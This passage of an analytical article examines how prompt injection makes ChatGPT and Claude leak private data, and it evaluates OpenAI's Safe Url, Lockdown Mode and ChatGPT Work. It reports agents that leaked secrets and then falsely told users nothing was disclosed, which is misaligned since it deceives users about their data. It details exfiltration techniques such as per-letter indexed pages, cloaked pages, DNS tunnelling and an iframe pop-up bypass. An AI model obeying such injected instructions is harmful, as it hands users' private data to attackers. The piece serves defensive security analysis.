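The word "quietly" is important because the user makes the final decision about some unverified addresses. The control is deterministic until that point, and then protection depends on whether the user understands what the warning displays. A colleague's name and street address at the end of a link would alarm most people, but the same data encoded in Base64, as in ShadowLeak, would look like the meaningless strings in ordinary web addresses.

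### Sources and sinks

Six weeks later, in its March 2026 article on prompt injection, OpenAI explained the reasoning behind the check. It used source-sink analysis, a security engineering method that traces how material from outside a program (the source) can reach an operation that does harm (the sink). In ShadowLeak, the source was the restructuring email and the sink was the tool that requested web addresses.

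A designer can block an attack at the source, where the injected text enters, or at the sink, where the agent acts or sends data. OpenAI doubts that filters can reliably catch well-written injections at the source, so it put the control at the sink. It aims to prevent dangerous actions and transmissions of sensitive information from happening silently.

Besides ordinary chat, OpenAI applied Safe Url to page visits and bookmarks in Atlas, and to searches and page visits in Deep Research. Bookmarks probably needed it because a saved address sends whatever it contains when someone opens it later. A search query also goes to a third party, as Rehberger showed with his Remote Matrix connector. Queries are harder to check because they are not pages that a crawler can record, and OpenAI did not explain how Safe Url handles them. Canvas, a ChatGPT workspace for writing and code, and ChatGPT's apps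 instead run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that can detect unexpected communications and ask for the user's consent.

The March article describes Safe Url as detecting when information from the conversation would go to a third party. In the January description, however, the software tests only whether an address is public, as a proxy for whether opening it would leak information. A news page published ten minutes ago may therefore fail the test even though its address contains no private data, and an attacker may still learn something from a public address that passes.

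Some outside evidence suggests that ChatGPT resists data theft better than the bare model does. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested hostile text on an OpenAI model through the developer API and on ChatGPT itself. The model leaked its secret in up to 100% of trials through the API, while ChatGPT leaked in none of 48 valid trials, a result compatible with a true rate as high as about 6%. The researchers could not see inside the product, so they did not attribute the difference to any one safeguard. Safe Url or the product's monitors may explain it.

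The same paper gives a good reason to want a control that does not depend on how an instruction is worded. An instruction to keep the secret confidential "in any form" cut leaks from 31.9% to zero, but leaks rose to 48.8% when the instruction listed specific forbidden behaviours without that catch-all phrase.

### A page for every letter

Safe Url stops the agent from opening addresses it has made up, but an attacker can still publish a set of pages in advance, wait for the crawler to record them, and then tell the agent which page stands for which letter.

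This is ZombieAgent's method with one more step. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, OpenAI responded to ZombieAgent by restricting ChatGPT from opening links found in emails unless they are in a well-known public index. The attacker must therefore first have 36 addresses in the index, one for each letter and digit. OpenAI acknowledges in its paper that this workaround remains possible, and Rehberger, who described the trick in 2023, thinks anyone with a largish website or blog probably has 36 indexed pages already. An attacker could also teach the model a code that uses thousands of pages.

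Suppose an attacker has 3,844 indexed pages, one for every pair of characters drawn from capital letters, small letters and digits (62 × 62). Each request then reveals two characters, so stealing a forty-character API key takes 20 requests. Without Safe Url, a single address of 2,000 characters could carry 50 such keys. The check therefore cuts what one request can carry about a thousandfold. That is enough to protect a folder of contracts, but an attacker can still steal a key, though more slowly and conspicuously.

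Rehberger suggested two further obstacles, which he had not tested against ChatGPT. OpenAI could cache each page for a few minutes, so that a second visit never reaches the attacker's server, or it could stop the agent from opening the same address twice in a session. Either measure would disrupt an attack that uses one address per letter, because letters repeat. Radware's numbered version would still work, since it had a separate address for each letter in each position and never needed one twice. However, a forty-character key of lowercase letters and digits would take 1,440 indexed pages. The attacker would have to do more work in public before the attack begins, and OpenAI could look for sites with that many nearly identical pages.

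Finally, he worried that some developers at a company as large as OpenAI would not know about the check, and that a new feature might fetch pages without it. The macOS and iOS apps had already lacked url_safe for a time.

### Anthropic's rule for Claude

Anthropic's web_fetch tool, which its Claude models use to open pages, checked where in the conversation an address came from, whereas OpenAI's software checks whether the address is public. The version of Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* from before July 2026 ruled out addresses that Claude had composed itself, addresses that came out of Claude's code environment, and addresses longer than 250 characters.

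| Kind of address | Safe Url | web_fetch before July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Typed by the user | Opens, by Rehberger's account | Opens |
| Returned by a search | Opens if the crawler has recorded it | Opens |
| Found in a page the agent has just read | Opens if the crawler has recorded it | Opens |
| Built by the model out of private data | Blocked, or a warning | Blocked |

The rule needs no index of the web, and ordinary software can enforce it. Willison (2025) had hoped the tool would allow only addresses from the user's prompts, and was disappointed that it also accepted addresses found in fetched pages. An attacker who wrote a fetched page could add addresses to the permitted set. Anthropic warned developers of a "residual risk" and advised them to use the tool only in trusted environments or with non-sensitive data. The permitted set also included addresses returned by a developer's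 tools, so if one of those tools read email, a link in a stranger's message would be permitted.

Ayush Paul exploited the permission for fetched pages in July 2026. His site, a fake coffee shop, claimed to be protected by Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from abuse, and to require AI assistants to authenticate by finding their user's profile letter by letter. Willison (2026) notes that only visitors identifying themselves as Claude saw this text, so a person who checked the site would have seen nothing odd. The private data came from Claude's memory of earlier chats and included details Paul had never stated. According to dyb's *The Read-Only Lie*, Claude had inferred his home city from the name of a high-school hackathon.

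Each page offered 27 links, one for each letter and one for a hyphen, so each choice of link conveyed log₂ 27 ≈ 4.75 bits. The stranger's name, employer and city came to about 30 characters, or roughly 143 bits, which is less than a text message can hold.

Safe Url would probably have blocked this site. Each link led to an address one letter longer than the last, so a crawler would have needed to record about 200 trillion pages to cover every possible ten-character name. A site with a separate page for each character in each position would need only 270 pages and could pass the check.

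Anthropic paid Paul no bounty, saying it had already found the problem internally. Its fix bans Claude from following links in fetched pages, so Claude can no longer click through a manual or a long list of results. Claude can still choose among search results, but an attacker can influence that choice only by getting many pages to rank. As a compromise, dyb proposes letting the agent follow links only on sites the user has named in the conversation. That seems better for most people, though it leaves the user to judge which sites to trust.

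### What a choice gives away

ZombieAgent and Paul's site both worked because choosing one of *k* links reveals up to log₂ *k* bits to anyone who can see the choice. Computer scientists call a path like this a covert channel, a term from a 1973 paper by Butler Lampson.

An agent can leak information without spelling it out in a web address. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) built an attack in which a page the agent reads contains an extra reference link to the attacker's site. The site offers a menu of topics, and the agent opens the one that suits its user's request, which leads to a narrower menu. In their example, the user has asked why influenza can be deadlier than Covid-19 for children. The agent picks "Biological Mechanisms" over "Clinical Outcomes", then "Immune Response" over "Pathogenesis", and after these two clicks the attacker has a fair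 idea of what the agent is researching.

They also measured how accurately an attacker could tell from other kinds of behaviour which of four topics the agent needed. A blind guess would be right 25% of the time. The accuracy figures count only trials in which the agent did something the attacker could observe.

| What the attacker observes | Correct inferences |
|---|---|
| Which link the agent opens | 93.8% |
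| Whether it opens a given link at all | 89.6% |
| How many requests it makes | 73.5% |
| The order of its requests | 67.9% |
| How much of a file it downloads | 62.4% |
| The delay before a request | 58.6% |

Across 500 questions from the StackExchange forums, the full attack recovered the concepts in a user's question with an average F1 score of 0.89. F1 combines the share of guesses that were right with the share of the correct concepts that were guessed, and a perfect score is 1. The attack used about 6.5 menus per question. Four published defences against hostile instructions or data theft changed the score by less than 0.03. This is unsurprising, because the agent sends out no private text and does nothing its user would object to.

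The tests covered Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and three other agents, but not ChatGPT. Safe Url should make the attack harder, because the attacker's program writes its menus during the attack, so the crawler cannot have seen them. An attacker could instead publish fixed menus beforehand, but these could not adapt to the user. Six rounds with four links each would require 5,460 pages.

Liang and colleagues propose a defence that hides the agent's choice of pages from outside observers. The software fetches and saves a fixed number of pages by a procedure that does not depend on the private context, and the agent then chooses among the saved copies. This cut the score from 0.89 to 0.39 without extra work for the model. Lockdown Mode's cached browsing, in which ChatGPT reads stored copies of pages, uses a similar approach.

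Agents may leak private data without an attacker. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested browser agents that learned a private fact on one site and then did an unrelated task on another. The user had told the agent not to reveal personal details to any website. In one scenario, the agent read that its user belonged to a trade union and later registered the user for a community event, either through the union or without naming an organization. Agents that knew of the membership chose the union route in 90.3% of sessions. Across 9,760 sessions with six models, agents that held a secret revealed it through such choices 61.1% of the time. In about a third of the leaking sessions, they then assured the user that they had disclosed nothing.

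The researchers designed these sites so that one option matched each possible secret, and few real sites are arranged this way. But nothing here would trigger Safe Url, because the registration pages could all be public and there was no hostile text. In OpenAI's terms, there was a sink but no source. The loss is small, usually a single fact sent to a site the user already meant to deal with. It matters most when the fact is a diagnosis or a political membership.

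### The channel through domain-name lookups

Checking addresses helps only if every route out passes through the check. For a time one of ChatGPT's did not.

ChatGPT can write and run Python code in an isolated environment, which OpenAI described as unable to make direct outbound requests. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) confirmed that ordinary attempts to connect failed, but the environment could still look up domain names. Before a computer connects to a site, it finds the numerical address behind the site's name by passing the name along a chain of servers that normally ends at one the name's owner controls. A program can therefore send stolen text to an attacker without connecting to any site, by looking up a made-up name that puts the text in front of the attacker's domain. Security engineers have long called this DNS tunnelling, after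 the Domain Name System that handles the lookups.

The attack began when the victim pasted a hostile prompt into a chat. Check Point suggested that an attacker could present the prompt as a productivity tip or a way to unlock paid features for free, which would also explain away any strange-looking text in it. After that, each new message could leak. The attacker could ask for the victim's words, text from uploaded files, or ChatGPT's conclusions, which are often shorter and more valuable than the documents they are based on.

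Check Point also built the attack into a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that anyone can configure and share, so the victim did not have to paste anything. The user uploaded laboratory results and described symptoms to a GPT set up as a personal doctor, and the attacker's server received the patient's name and the medical assessment. When the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT confidently said it had not.

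The model operated as though its code environment could not send data out, so it did not treat the lookups as a transfer that needed the user's approval, and no warning appeared. When a custom GPT sends data to an outside service by the official route, the user sees the destination and the data and has to agree. An attacker could also put commands in the replies to the lookups and run them inside the environment, where the safety checks on ChatGPT's answers did not apply.

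The product's designers believed they had removed the outbound channel, one part of the lethal trifecta, from the place where ChatGPT handled users' files. Safe Url did not help because ChatGPT opened no web address. OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem itself, and it finished deploying the fix on 20 February 2026, a little over three weeks after publishing its account of Safe Url. Check Point did not describe the fix.

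## Lockdown Mode

OpenAI released Lockdown Mode on 13 February 2026, a week before it finished closing the domain-name leak. The setting shuts most of ChatGPT's outbound channels at once. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organizations on the Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans. On 4 June, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts, including free ones, and to companies that run their own Business subscriptions.

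Lockdown Mode follows Willison's advice more closely than any other OpenAI design. It leaves private data and untrusted content in place and removes as much of the outbound channel as OpenAI could find. Ordinary software blocks these routes, so an attacker cannot reopen one with a more persuasive email. OpenAI built the mode for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organizations, and it is off unless a user or an administrator turns it on.

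### What the mode switches off

OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* lists the features that the setting disables or limits. The last column of the table below shows which channel each restriction closes.

| Feature | What happens in Lockdown Mode | Outbound channel this closes |
|---|---|---|
| Live web browsing | ChatGPT reads only cached pages | Web addresses that ChatGPT opens, as in ZombieAgent |
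| Web images | ChatGPT does not fetch them and may not show images in ordinary answers | Image addresses that the user's device requests, as in Zenity's attack |
| Deep Research | Off | The page requests used in ShadowLeak, and search queries to a hostile connector |
| Agent mode | Off | Page requests, forms and messages sent from signed-in sites |
| Canvas networking | Users cannot let code made in Canvas use the network | Requests sent by that code |
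| File downloads | ChatGPT cannot download files for data analysis | Data in the address of a requested file |
| Live connectors, on personal and self-serve Business accounts | Blocked | Queries that the connector's operator can read |
| App write actions, on the same accounts | Blocked | Emails, shared documents and calendar entries |

ChatGPT normally prompts the user for permission before code in Canvas accesses the network, and a user in a hurry may agree. Lockdown Mode blocks that access without offering the choice. Users can still upload files and generate images, neither of which requires ChatGPT to connect to a third party.

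When Lockdown Mode reached personal accounts in June, it still allowed connectors that read data ChatGPT had already synced but blocked those that queried a service live, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more*. Searching a stored copy sends no query to the connector's operator, which closes the route Rehberger used with Remote Matrix. OpenAI now describes the restriction more loosely, saying the mode blocks live access and write actions "when those actions conflict with its security protections", and does not explain which ones, if any, do not conflict.

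Suppose a user with Lockdown Mode on has a synced mailbox containing the restructuring email from ShadowLeak. ChatGPT may still read the email and act on it by looking up the employee's name and address. But Deep Research is off, ordinary browsing cannot reach the attacker's server, and the mail app cannot send messages. The user may get a strange or misleading answer, but the address stays in the conversation.

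OpenAI's list omits one possible exfiltration route. Hostile text might lead ChatGPT to put private data in a link's address and invite the user to click it. Clicking the link would send the data from the user's own browser. OpenAI does not describe any change to links in Lockdown Mode, so protection here presumably depends on Safe Url and the user's caution.

### Why cached pages keep data in

In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT opens web pages by reading copies already stored in OpenAI's cache. OpenAI says no live request leaves the network it controls. An attacker who persuades ChatGPT to open a particular address therefore learns nothing, because the request never reaches the attacker's server.

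Using cached pages also closes a gap left by Safe Url, in which an attacker works out stolen text by seeing which public pages the agent opens. ChatGPT may still open the same pages, but only OpenAI can see which ones.

The protection works only if OpenAI fills the cache without regard to what users are asking. If a request for a missing page caused the crawler to fetch it, the attacker would see the crawler arrive and could still receive data, though with a delay. OpenAI's statement about live requests rules out an immediate fetch. OpenAI also warns that search results may be limited, stale or unavailable, as one would expect if ChatGPT does without pages that OpenAI has not stored.

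Hostile text can reach ChatGPT through a cached page because the cache copies whatever the page contained. An attacker can publish instructions and wait for OpenAI to store the page, and ChatGPT will then read them whenever a user's question leads it there. OpenAI says that cached pages can carry hostile instructions, as can uploaded files. Lockdown Mode was not meant to stop those instructions from distorting an answer, for example by making ChatGPT recommend the attacker's product or leave out a warning.

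### The gaps OpenAI states

OpenAI does not guarantee that data cannot leak. It says risk may remain through enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features, and undiscovered techniques.

In organizations, apps are the largest of these gaps. When a company manages its staff's accounts, Lockdown Mode does not automatically disable every app, because some essential work relies on them. Administrators decide which apps, and which actions within each app, people in the mode can use. The executives for whom OpenAI designed the mode may therefore have an app that can send messages, even though someone with a free account cannot use one.

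OpenAI gives administrators a guide to the risk, which depends mostly on who could see the result of an action.

| Risk | Apps and actions |
|---|---|
| High, not recommended | Any action by an untrusted app |
| High, not recommended | Write actions by a trusted app when outsiders might see the result |
| Medium, use with caution | Write actions by a trusted app when only trusted people can see the result |
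| Medium, use with caution | Read actions by a trusted app |
| Medium, use with caution | Sources that an administrator has indexed in advance |

Nothing on the list counts as low risk. Reading through a trusted app sends the query only to that app's operator, but it also brings in private data that an attacker could steal by another route. The distinction between write actions whose effects an attacker can see and those whose effects are hidden is useful but hard to apply. A comment on an internal document is safe until a colleague shares the document with a supplier, and an administrator who approved comments months earlier may never find out. OpenAI advises against enabling a write action unless the administrator can confirm that its effects are hidden from an attacker.

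Users of personal and self-serve accounts can also turn the mode off for a single chat, from a label beside the message box or from the chat's menu. Careful users can do by hand what Meta's guide recommends for each session, keeping the mode on for conversations about their own files and turning it off to research something on the open web. But the exception has the same weakness as the sign-in approval in Atlas's logged-out mode. A hostile file could lead ChatGPT to report that it cannot finish the job while the mode is on, and a user who wants the job finished may then turn the mode off in the chat that contains the file.

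Memory makes the exception riskier, because Lockdown Mode does not change how memory works. If a poisoned file got ChatGPT to save an instruction, as Radware's did in 2025, that instruction might be unable to send data out until the user opened a chat with the mode off. OpenAI has fixed the attack Radware reported, but anyone who uses the exception would be safer with memory off.

Lockdown Mode does not cover Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Developers control Codex's internet access separately and can restrict it to chosen sites and certain kinds of request. Someone who has turned on Lockdown Mode to protect a confidential project may therefore still have an agent with open network access working on that project.

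### Whether it covers ChatGPT Work

OpenAI's documentation does not make clear whether Lockdown Mode applies to ChatGPT Work, the agent that replaced agent mode in July 2026. The Lockdown Mode help page, which OpenAI updated at the start of December, still lists agent mode as a disabled feature and does not mention Work or its cloud browser.

The general rules seem to cover Work. If they do, Work could read only cached pages, download nothing and write to no connected app. That would remove most of its usefulness, so one might expect OpenAI to disable it or restrict it heavily in Lockdown Mode. But OpenAI limits its promise to ChatGPT and "supported OpenAI products", and Codex is exempt, so an agent can fall outside the mode even when its user has turned the mode on. Until OpenAI says more, it would be unwise to assume that the mode protects a task given to Work.

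### The preview that got round it

In the only independent test of Lockdown Mode that has become public, Check Point, which also found the domain-name leak, sent chat messages to its own server with the mode on. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026, and Check Point published its findings in early November, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026).

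The data left through HTML previews. ChatGPT can run the web page code it writes and show the page inside the chat, but a hostile prompt may have influenced that code. OpenAI ran the preview inside two nested frames (pages embedded in other pages), which kept it away from ChatGPT's cookies and stored data. A script asked the user for permission before the preview loaded anything from outside or opened a new window.

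However, the frames' underlying permissions still allowed pop-up windows, including ones free of the frames' restrictions. OpenAI's script had replaced the function that opens a window with one that asked for approval first. Check Point created another frame inside the preview. The new frame had its own unmodified copy of the original function, which Check Point used to open a window that neither the preview's restrictions nor Lockdown Mode controlled.

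In *ChatGPT Locked the Doors and Left a Window Open*, Brinsa (2026) describes a malicious custom GPT that Check Point built. In an older ChatGPT desktop app, it passed on the victim's messages during the chat without any click or approval. In an ordinary web browser, the victim first had to click inside the preview, because browsers block unrequested pop-ups. Check Point also used the window to display a fake ChatGPT update, which could trick a user into installing malware.

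Check Point called the desktop version zero-click, but the victim still had to be using something the attacker supplied. It named a malicious prompt, a malicious GPT and a shared chat as starting points. It did not report triggering the theft from a cached page or a synced email, which would have been much worse because those arrive without the user choosing them.

Brinsa notes that OpenAI's list of restricted features did not include HTML previews, which ChatGPT gained in February 2026, the month OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode. Rehberger had worried about the same kind of failure with Safe Url, where a new feature contacts outside servers without passing through the check. Lockdown Mode closes specific routes, so its protection depends on how complete the list is. A stricter design would block all outside traffic from the application with a few exceptions, but that is hard to do in a browser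 or desktop app that has to contact servers to work.

This is still a better kind of failure than a model failing to recognize an attack. Check Point found a mistake in the software, and TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that OpenAI corrected it on its servers. A retrained model may still follow the instructions in a reworded email, but the corrected preview should block this route whatever the attacker writes. In the meantime, personal users had relied on the mode for 106 days, and business users for longer, with no sign that anything was wrong. Neither Check Point nor OpenAI has reported that criminals used the flaw.

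A week before Check Point's publication, the firm Parameter Labs described a second flaw in the same previews. An attacker could publish a chat through ChatGPT's normal sharing feature, and if the recipient clicked its preview, the attacker's code could use the recipient's login to make requests to ChatGPT as that person. Restricting ChatGPT's tools would probably not have helped, because the attacker no longer needed them.

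OpenAI has separate protections for accounts. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Rolling Out ChatGPT Account Security Controls* describes Active Sessions, which shows where an account is signed in, and an optional setting that replaces passwords with passkeys or physical security keys. It is not obvious that either would have stopped code that ran inside a session the victim had already opened.

### Elevated Risk labels

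On the day it announced Lockdown Mode, OpenAI introduced a standard "Elevated Risk" warning label for features that it considers useful but not yet safe enough for general use. The label, which has an exclamation mark inside a shield, was to appear in ChatGPT, Atlas and Codex. It means that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address a feature's risks, most often prompt injection. OpenAI's example was the Codex setting for internet access, where the label comes with an explanation of what changes and when access is appropriate.

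The label does not restrict a feature's access to private data or its outbound channel. According to *Elevated Risk labels*, OpenAI offers labelled features as optional early access, outside its standard warranties. Users who turn one on therefore take on some of the risk that OpenAI would otherwise bear, and OpenAI asks them to do so only if they understand that risk.

Users may need to understand a lot to judge the risk of developer mode, which lets them connect ChatGPT to any tool that follows the Model Context Protocol standard. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode* carries the risk label and calls the feature "powerful but dangerous". Developer mode removes the limit that Rehberger encountered in 2025, when custom connectors could only search and fetch. ChatGPT asks before a write action by default, but it relies on a tag supplied by the tool to decide whether an action is read-only. A hostile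 tool could presumably tag its actions as read-only and receive data without ChatGPT asking the user. The Decoder reported in June that users could not have developer mode and Lockdown Mode on together, which protects them more reliably than the label does.

OpenAI says it will remove a label once safeguards have reduced the risk enough for general use. It has not said how it will measure that.

### What an optional mode implies

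Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, wrote that the consumer release of Lockdown Mode "looks really good to me" because it restricts the outbound channel with deterministic mechanisms instead of relying on an AI system, which a clever attacker could subvert, to judge each case. He concluded that if people need a special mode to get this protection, ChatGPT's default settings do not provide robust protection against a sufficiently determined attempt to steal data.

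OpenAI said in February that most users do not need Lockdown Mode. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls out a Lockdown Mode for extra protection against prompt injection* describes it as an extra layer on top of protections that OpenAI already considers robust. Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, said the mode was for people at higher risk because of who they are, what they work on or the data they handle, and thought the loss of features was worthwhile for them.

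Willison and OpenAI disagree less than they seem to, because Willison's claim is about what happens when a capable attacker tries, while OpenAI's is mainly about how likely that is for an ordinary user. OpenAI's announcement supports Willison on the first question. In it, OpenAI explains that Lockdown Mode turns some features off entirely because the company cannot give strong deterministic guarantees of data safety for them. Those features are on by default for users outside the mode, who therefore lack the guarantees.

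It is harder to judge whether most people can do without Lockdown Mode, as OpenAI says. No published report documents a theft from a ChatGPT user's linked account, which supports OpenAI's view. But that reasoning depends on attackers choosing their victims, and they can send a hostile email to a million addresses for almost nothing. Stuckey's third criterion, the data people handle, arguably covers anyone whose linked mailbox receives password resets and medical letters. OpenAI also seems to have become less confident. In June, according to The Decoder, its help page said that prompt injection was "not currently a major risk", though its impact could grow. By December, the page described prompt injection as a known security risk.

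Lockdown Mode is more useful than another filter that tries to detect prompt injections, because it keeps private data in the conversation after an injection has succeeded. The Decoder called it a band-aid because it leaves prompt injection unsolved, as OpenAI acknowledges. That label undervalues the design, since nobody has solved prompt injection.

The more serious objection is that the people who gain the most from Lockdown Mode, those who have linked a mailbox and a calendar, lose the live research and automated replies for which many of them linked the accounts. People who never link an account or upload anything private have little to protect. *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Millions of Eligible Users* (Jungco, 2026) suggests that organizations may need to define when staff should use the mode, for instance with confidential documents or regulated data. The millions in that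 title are people who could turn the mode on, and there is no public figure for how many have.

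## ChatGPT Work since July 2026

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Work on 9 July 2026 as an agent that can act across a user's apps and files, work on a project for hours and produce finished documents, spreadsheets or websites. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) gives the example of turning customer research into a campaign brief, then into marketing material for several countries. Work replaced ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI began winding down Atlas on the same day. Work combines the three conditions of the lethal trifecta more freely than ChatGPT agent did at its launch.

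### Two products under one name

Willison (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Work*, describes ChatGPT Work as two products, which he calls Work Cloud and Work Local. Work Cloud runs on OpenAI's servers, and people use it through the ChatGPT website or phone apps. Work Local is part of the desktop app that grew out of Codex and can open files and run programs on the user's computer. OpenAI announced the desktop version for every plan, including the free one, but Willison found in late August that both versions required a subscription of at least $20 a month.

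OpenAI explained the difference by saying that desktop conversations and local files stay on that computer, which Willison (2026) quoted as an unsuccessful attempt at clarity. This describes where the files are stored, but an agent that has read a file may still be able to send its contents elsewhere.

Work Local shares much of what made Atlas risky. Its built-in browser keeps its own cookies and logins, so it exposes no accounts unless the user signs in to them there. But according to OpenAI's developer documentation, the agent can also work in the user's regular Chrome browser, including on sites where the user is already signed in. The same documentation describes a plugin that lets the agent operate other desktop programs, which OpenAI had barred Atlas's agent from doing.

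It takes some effort to find out what restrains the desktop agent. Harmonic Security's *Securing ChatGPT Work* notes that most of OpenAI's documentation on sandboxing and approvals is still filed under Codex. Harmonic sells security products, but the complaint is fair, because an accountant who uses Work to reconcile invoices is unlikely to look for its limits in documentation written for programmers.

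### What each feature adds

The table covers the cloud version, which Willison examined in detail.

| Feature | Private data | Untrusted content | Outbound channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected apps | Yes, such as mail, files and calendars | Yes, since strangers can send mail and share files | Yes, where an app can send or share |
| Chrome browser | Yes, on sites where the user has signed in | Yes, any page it opens | Yes, through page requests, forms and messages |
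| Code with internet access | Only files in the workspace | Yes, anything the code downloads | Yes, apparently to any server |
| Files shared between sessions | Yes, whatever earlier tasks saved | Yes, if an earlier task saved outside material | Not by themselves |
| Published websites | Not by themselves | Not by themselves | Yes, if the user makes the site public |
| Scheduled tasks | Not by themselves | Not by themselves | Not by themselves |

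Code execution is the biggest change. In ordinary ChatGPT, a proxy stops the model's code from reaching websites. In Work, the code can install software, copy projects from GitHub and exchange data with other services. Users can restrict its access to a list of domains, but Willison found that the default appeared to allow all of them. The equivalent environment in Anthropic's Claude allows only a very short list of domains.

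The attackers in the earlier demonstrations had to work hard to get data out. Zenity put API keys in an image's address, and Radware had ChatGPT send out a mailbox's contents one letter at a time. A program with open internet access can upload a whole folder in one request to a server the attacker has just set up. Safe Url would be little help here even if OpenAI applied it to this traffic, because a program can put the data in the body of a request and leave the address looking ordinary.

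The browser is a full copy of Chrome that can fill in forms and run code on the pages it opens. OpenAI's early instructions for it suggested tracking a package by combining information from a connected email account with a public tracking page. To do this, the agent has to read the mailbox and then type something from it into a website. If an attacker sent a fake delivery notice with a link to a fake tracking page, the notice would match what the agent was looking for.

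The files that Work sessions share are easier to overlook. Ordinary ChatGPT starts each conversation with an empty set of files that no other conversation can open. Work creates a folder for each session and keeps it, and Willison had 171 by the end of August. As far as he could tell, every running session could see all the folders, and a change made in one session appeared immediately in the others.

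This undermines the recommendation in Meta's guide to count an agent's properties separately for each session. Suppose someone has Work summarize their bank statements on Monday and research holiday rentals on Tuesday, with no connected accounts in the second task. The agent may still be able to open the statements, or a spreadsheet made from them, while it reads strangers' web pages. Conversely, a hostile file that the agent downloaded on Tuesday will still be there when the agent next handles something private. The agent would have to open the file for either problem to matter, but it normally looks through old files.

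Work can also publish websites, which can run their own software and store data. Willison asked it to find every place in London with a carving or picture of a pelican feeding its young on its own blood, and to build a site about them. From that one request, the agent read the open web, found 28 places and put the results on a server. New sites are private to the user by default, so stealing data this way would require the agent or the user to change that setting.

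Attackers can publish such sites too, on an OpenAI domain. A company that approves OpenAI's domains might therefore also be approving an attacker's server. Something similar happened when PromptArmor used Anthropic's servers to receive files from Claude Cowork.

Scheduled tasks matter because they run without the user starting them. ChatGPT agent could already run tasks on a timetable, but Work can also start one in response to an event. One of OpenAI's examples is updating a presentation whenever new feedback arrives by email. In ShadowLeak, the hostile email had no effect until the victim asked for a report on the inbox. With an email-triggered task, an attacker could choose a time when nobody is watching and start the agent by sending an email.

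### Which of the 2025 limits survived

| ChatGPT agent at launch | ChatGPT Work |
|---|---|
| Code could download only images and certain datasets | Gone, with an optional list of allowed domains |
| Connectors could only read | Gone, since apps can also make changes |
| Watch Mode paused the agent if the user left a sensitive site | No counterpart in the cloud browser's documentation |
| Memory was off | Unclear, but files now last from task to task |
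| The user typed passwords out of the model's sight | Kept, with an added check for phishing |
| The agent asked before purchases and emails | Kept, with settings that can relax it for apps |
| No described check before opening a new site | Added, and on by default |

OpenAI warned in the 2025 system card that it might revisit three of these limits: the restriction on code, Watch Mode and the ban on memory. Ordinary software could enforce all three without relying on the model to recognize an attack. OpenAI appears to have dropped the first two, and it is unclear whether the third still applies. It has also dropped the read-only rule for connectors, which software could enforce too. Confirmations remain, but they depend on the model to judge when to ask.

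The new check before opening a website is an improvement. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* describes three settings. "Always ask", the default, makes the agent request permission for each site. "Auto approve" lets ChatGPT decide after checking the site's relevance and risk, and "Always allow", which OpenAI discourages, lets the agent open any site without asking. A user who keeps the default would see the name of an attacker's server before the browser contacted it. If they tire of the requests and choose "Auto approve", another model judgement replaces this deterministic control. The setting governs the browser and presumably doesn't cover requests sent by the agent's code.

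Signing in is now safer in one respect, because a second model checks the login page for signs of phishing before the user types anything. As with ChatGPT agent, though, the login stays on OpenAI's computer after the task ends, as Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* emphasizes. MacStories' reviewer signed in to two sites on an iPhone and found the agent still signed in when he used it from his Mac.

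Websites can tell that a visitor is ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, the browser signs its requests so that site owners can verify them, and services such as Akamai and Cloudflare still list it as ChatGPT Agent. This helps honest sites admit the agent and block impostors, but it also lets a hostile site show one page to ChatGPT and another to people, as Ayush Paul's fake coffee shop did with Claude.

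### Willison's question to OpenAI

Willison concluded on 30 August that Work meets all three conditions of the lethal trifecta, and he asked OpenAI to explain how it defends users. The cloud version does meet them, because in a single task it can read a linked mailbox, open any page the user allows and run code that can contact outside servers.

OpenAI had described some defences in July. On the web version, administrators of company workspaces can manage connected tools, configure browser use and network access, and restrict sensitive actions. They can also obtain records of Work conversations and actions. Limiting the code environment to a few necessary domains deterministically closes the widest outbound channel. The records give an employer some chance of noticing a theft, a chance ShadowLeak's victims would not have had.

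OpenAI provides two kinds of control for connected apps. One determines what an app can do, so an administrator could let a mail app read messages but not send them. The other determines when ChatGPT asks before acting, and its options include "Never ask". The first is much more useful against attackers, because they cannot trick the agent into an action that the app does not offer.

People with personal accounts have fewer controls. They can refuse to link accounts, keep the browser on "Always ask" and, if they know the option exists, restrict the agent's code to chosen domains. OpenAI's July announcement also mentions Auto-review, in which a separate model examines important actions involving connected tools before the agent takes them. But it describes no default limit on where the agent's code may send data, which is the part of Willison's question that most needs an answer.

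### How well the models resist

Because the channel is open by default, much depends on whether the model follows instructions in hostile text. OpenAI reports better results on this.

Work launched with GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna, in descending order of size and cost. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, reports results for a stronger model. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, except in the last row, which gives the chance that at least one of 15 tries succeeded.

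| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Known attacks in material from connectors | 0.0% | Not run |
| Stronger attacks in search and tool results | 9.0% | Not run |
| Attacks by OpenAI's automated attacker, in outside content | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan's selected attacks, 15 tries each | 27.0% | 8.5% |

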